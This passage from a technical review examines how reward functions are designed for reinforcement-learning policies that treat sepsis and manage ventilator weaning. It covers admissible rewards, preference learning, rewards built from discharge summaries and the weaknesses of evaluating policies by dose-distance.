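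The learned policies are also hard to reconcile with the method, because they generally recommended 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians gave. If the inferred reward described the clinicians' goals, and they were meeting those goals reasonably well, the best policy should have closely resembled their practice. Yu and Huang do not report the inferred weights, so readers cannot even check that a rise in lactate lowers the reward.

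### Keeping the reward close to current practice

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) ask which rewards are safe to use with past records, rather than which one is the true reward. They argue that if a designer's reward produces a policy very different from what experts did, the designer has more likely forgotten an important constraint than discovered a better treatment.

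They write the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurements, with weights w. If μ lists the discounted total of each measurement under a policy, the expected return is w·μ. A set of weights is consistent if the return of the policy it produces stays close to the return of the clinicians' treatment, whose totals are μ_b:

w·μ_b / (1 + ε) ≤ w·μ ≤ w·μ_b / (1 − ε)

With ε at 0.9, the value used for ventilation, a positive return may be from about half to ten times the clinicians' return. A set of weights is evaluable if the lower confidence limit of the estimated return is at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate. For example, an estimate of 10 with a lower limit of 4 passes if Δ is 0.9 but fails if Δ is 0.5. Weights that pass both tests are admissible. If a designer proposes weights that fail, an algorithm searches for the nearest admissible ones.

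Prasad and colleagues applied this to weaning, the decision when to take a patient off the ventilator. They used hourly records of 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III and penalized three things: more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reintubation (putting the breathing tube back), and abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. As printed, the formula for the time penalty instead gives a bonus during the first 48 hours. The table shows how the method adjusted four simple proposals, and the effective sample size for evaluating the policy before and after the adjustment.

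| What the designer penalises | Adjusted weight on long ventilation | Adjusted weight on reintubation | Adjusted weight on instability | Effective sample size, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 2.0 → 13.3 |
| Reintubation only | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| Instability only | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 113.1 → 119.1 |
| All three equally | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 79.9 → 95.6 |

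Penalising only long ventilation produces a policy that matches the treatment of almost no recorded patient. The adjustment adds small penalties for reintubation and instability, which the designer should have included anyway, and raises the effective sample size from 2 to 13, still very small for a test set of 3,883 admissions. Some of the other adjustments make no medical sense. A negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus, so the weights in the third row slightly reward reintubation. The discount factor of 0.9 is also too low for this problem, because with hourly steps a penalty 48 hours away counts for less than 1% of its size.

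Most of the admissible weights heavily penalise instability off the ventilator, which favours late weaning. Prasad and colleagues recognise that this may reflect a bias in the records, because clinicians tend to wean too cautiously, which prolongs intensive care stays. A reward that stays close to current practice can therefore preserve its errors. The records also cover only patients who left hospital successfully after ventilation, so they contain no deaths from which to judge when caution was justified.

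The same paper illustrates the adjustment with a simulation of HIV treatment. The simulated records came from a program trained with a weight of −0.1 on the amount of virus and 0.5 on immune cells. The method started with weights of −0.33 and 0.33 and arrived at −0.11 and 0.57, closer to those behind the recorded treatment. Those weights reflected the right goal in this simulation, but if the recorded treatment had followed a mistaken goal, the method would have moved towards it in the same way.

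This would have mattered for breath size in ARDS. When doctors routinely used large breaths, few patients' records would have matched a policy of 6 mL per kilogram. A reward that favoured small breaths would probably have failed the test for evaluable weights, although the ARDS Network's trial later found that small breaths saved about one patient in eleven. Prasad and colleagues see reward design as a series of small steps, in which hospitals try a slightly different policy, collect new records and then reconsider the reward. This would be safer than a sudden change of practice, but it would be slow to find a better policy that differs greatly from current practice, and might never find it.

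### From comparisons to a reward

Preference learning does not assume that clinicians treated patients well, only that someone can recognise a better course afterwards. Most methods connect comparisons to rewards through the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two trajectories, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If stay A has a return of 2 and stay B has a return of 1, the model predicts that the judge will prefer A 73% of the time. The prediction is 95% for returns of 4 and 1, and 50% for equal returns. A program adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it predicts 50% for every pair. However, comparisons of whole stays don't show which dose made one stay better than the other, and Skalse and colleagues found that this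 kind of data also leaves the reward partly undetermined.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, compare single doses instead of whole stays. They want a policy whose decisions a doctor could check against a few facts about the patient. Two programs debate a pair of doses, one chosen by the policy in training and the other by a policy trained on the 2017 reward of Raghu and colleagues. The programs take turns naming six of the 44 measurements. A judge, a network trained with the Bradley-Terry model, then decides which dose those six support better. The policy gains 5 points if its dose wins and loses 5 if it does not, and a weight λ sets how much this counts relative to the 2017 reward.

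The debate is a good way to select evidence. The judge identified the preferred dose 65% of the time from six random measurements and nearly 90% of the time from six chosen by the debaters. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when Sukovic and Radanovic added an opponent trained to mislead the judge, but it fell to 38% with a program that had learned to argue without an opponent.

Sukovic and Radanovic took 18,585 patients from MIMIC-III and paired each recorded dose with a random alternative. Instead of asking doctors to judge the pairs, they assumed that a human judge would always prefer the recorded dose. The debate reward therefore rewards resembling clinicians and has the same drawback as the admissible rewards. Finding out whether the method captures anything else will require judgments from real doctors, who sometimes disagree with their colleagues' doses.

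*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases in which a clinician overrides a program's treatment advice. The clinician may have a different aim or may have misjudged the advice, so the method estimates the clinician's competence separately from their preferences. Hospitals that already use such programs could collect real disagreements as a by-product.

### A reward from discharge summaries

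The summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies contain judgements that the measurements do not. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, by Tan, Chan and colleagues, turns these summaries into a reward for decisions about fluids and vasopressors. The study used 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, and the patient died in hospital in 15.3% of them.

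The language model GPT-OSS-120B first gives each summary a score for the whole course:

| Score | Course of the illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rapid death, with possibly avoidable elements |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or discharge to a hospice |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gives the summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals about the treatment of sepsis. In the published example, a patient needed norepinephrine only briefly, received two stents for blocked heart arteries and went home. The model gave the patient's course a 4 because of chronic heart failure and gave the summary a relevance score of 0.82.

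Tan and colleagues then pair stays with different scores and train a second network on these pairs with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. This network assigns a reward to every combination of state and dose, and the rewards should add up to more over the stay with the higher score. Because the language model scores only the stay as a whole, the second network has to learn how much each step contributed. Each pair's weight is the gap between its scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. Scores of 5 and 2 with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, while scores of 4 and 3 with ratings of 0.5 each give 0.25.

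After training, Tan and colleagues clip the most extreme rewards and pass the rest through a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single rewards but not always the order of stays ranked by total reward. In a hypothetical example, one stay has rewards of 3 and −1, totaling 2, and another has rewards of 1 and 0.5, totaling 1.5. After tanh, the totals are 0.23 and 1.22, so the order reverses. Tan and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

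Finally, Tan and colleagues use the same algorithm to train separate policies on this reward and on three conventional ones. The first conventional reward is survival alone, and the second combines SOFA, lactate and survival. The third subtracts the NEWS2 score, divided by 20, in every window before the last, then gives −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. This NEWS2 reward is a weak baseline because it can score a survivor below a patient who dies early. A patient who stays at a NEWS2 of 8 for 18 windows and survives receives a total of −6.8, while one with the same score who dies in the second window receives only −1.4. Tan and colleagues conclude from the comparison with NEWS2 that their reward does better because of its quality and not merely because it gives frequent feedback, but a better-designed frequent reward would have been a fairer test.

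### How well the scores and the reward match outcomes

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. For relevance, the values were lower (0.661 and 0.684). The model evidently scores a summary much as a doctor would, but part of the agreement is easy to achieve because the summary states whether the patient died, and this alone separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest.

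The next table gives the rank correlation between each reward, added up over the stay, and several outcomes. Organ support means vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score runs from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (home without further care).

| Reward | Days alive without organ support, first week | Time until shock resolves | Death in hospital | Fluid given | Vasopressor given | Discharge score |
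|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Same, without relevance ratings | 0.44 | −0.19 | −0.55 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 and survival | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled summary scores | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

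The learned reward follows every outcome except death more closely than the conventional rewards do. Its closer match to the discharge score is partly built in, because the language model's instructions cover how to account for the patient's destination. Heavy treatment may receive low rewards only because sicker patients are given more drugs.

The table gives a correlation of −0.64 between death and a reward of +R for survival and −R for death, where a perfect correlation would be expected. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains this. The likely reason is that returns are discounted with γ at 0.99. A survivor's return is then 0.91R if the record has 10 windows and 0.84R if it has 18, so survivors with records of different lengths no longer tie. For a score without ties and an outcome that affects a share p of patients, the largest possible rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is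 0.62 when p is 15.3%. Patients with equally long records still tie, which raises this limit a little. The survival-only reward therefore probably separates deaths from survivals perfectly, and −0.64 is close to the strongest correlation possible.

By the same arithmetic, the learned reward's correlation of −0.57 means that the survivor had the higher total in about 96% of pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. That is surprisingly high, since the corresponding figure for SOFA-2 and death in intensive care is 79%, and the network's input covers at most 72 hours and does not include the outcome. On records from Amsterdam, where Tan and colleagues applied a version of the reward without retraining it, the correlation was −0.69, which corresponds to 98%. Before anyone relies on the reward, it would be worth checking whether information about the outcome got into the records or the calculation.

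### Do patients do better when doctors follow the policy?

Tan and colleagues measured how far the clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations, averaged this distance over the stay, and related it to outcomes after adjusting for age, SOFA, chronic illness, lactate, ventilation and shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure). They did not use off-policy evaluation because each policy has its own reward, so the estimates would not be comparable. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

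| Outcome | Discharge summaries | SOFA, lactate and survival | Survival only | NEWS2 and survival | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, log-odds | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Days alive without organ support, first week | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolves | 7.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | −4.2 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
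| Fluid per window, mL | 61 | 17 | 18 | 32 | 15 |

For death, the policy trained on summaries does about as well as those trained on survival. A log-odds of 0.48 means that the odds of death are 1.6 times as high for each additional standard deviation of distance. The summary-based policy has stronger associations with recovery than any other policy. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, where Tan and colleagues retrained the policies. There, the figures for death were 0.54 for the summary-based policy and 0.58 to 0.60 for the two survival-based ones. For days without organ support, they were −0.59 for the summary-based policy and −0.47 to −0.52 for the survival-based ones.

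This kind of evidence has been unreliable. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* cited low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy as a sign of "the validity of the learned policy". *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* then plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses for two other policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both curves looked similarly convincing. The curve for no treatment only shows that sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Riachi and colleagues conclude that higher mortality at larger dose differences is not evidence for a policy.

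Tan and colleagues adjust for severity at the start, which removes part of this problem but not the effect of patients getting sicker later, which also leads doctors to raise the dose. Two of the recovery measures also depend directly on the treatment. A day on a vasopressor can't count as a day without organ support, and the study counts a patient as in shock for as long as the vasopressor runs. If a policy recommends little vasopressor, a patient who receives a lot of it is far from the policy, has fewer days without support and takes longer to leave shock, whether or not the drug helped. This could explain much of the learned policy's advantage, because it recommends minimal treatment for patients with low SOFA scores. The large figure for fluid could likewise reflect little more than low recommended doses.

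Tan and colleagues regard the random policy as a check against such effects and call its associations weak or inconsistent. Yet greater distance from random doses is associated with 4.2 fewer hours of shock and, in Amsterdam, with more deaths (log-odds 0.24, confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). Although random doses contain no medical knowledge, the distance from them still depends on what the doctor gave. On a scale from 0 to 4, a random dose is on average 2 levels away from no drug and only 1.2 levels away from a medium dose. Patients who needed no vasopressor are therefore far from the random policy, and they also have little shock. The study does not include a policy of never treating, which would have been a more informative comparison than random doses.

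### What the summaries leave out

The doctor who writes a discharge summary knows how the stay ended. The summary may therefore describe two patients differently even if their first three days were alike, emphasising overwhelming illness in the one who died and prompt treatment in the one who recovered. The outcome can then influence the score given to the treatment. Notes written during the stay would avoid part of this problem, and Tan and colleagues suggest using them in future work, though mainly to obtain rewards that change over time.

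The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, while the policy controls at most 72 hours of it. The patient with the stents received a 4 because of heart failure that was not caused by the fluids or vasopressors chosen in those hours. The summary also stops at discharge, so a patient who goes home in good condition and dies a month later keeps a score of 5.

The scale ranks a slow death above a rapid one because a rapid death is more likely to have been avoidable. That may be reasonable for judging the quality of care, but a reward trained on the scale gives points for delaying a death from day 2 to day 20. Training also gives the gap between scores of 1 and 2 the same weight as the gap between 2 and 3, which separates death from survival. Many patients and families would not choose two more weeks of failing treatment, and few would value them as highly as leaving hospital alive.

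Patients could supply such rankings themselves. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) proposes this for chronic diseases, where more effective treatments often have worse side effects. It uses a questionnaire to estimate how much each patient cares about effectiveness and toxicity, combines the two outcomes with those weights, and lets the weights change between stages of treatment. In an invented example, treatment A scores 80 for effectiveness and 40 for tolerability, and treatment B scores 60 and 80. A is better, by 72 to 64, for a patient who gives effectiveness 80% of the weight, but B is better, by 70 to 60, if the weights are equal. A sedated patient in septic shock can't fill in a questionnaire, so in intensive care the weights would have to come from relatives, the patient's earlier statements or people who have survived a similar illness.
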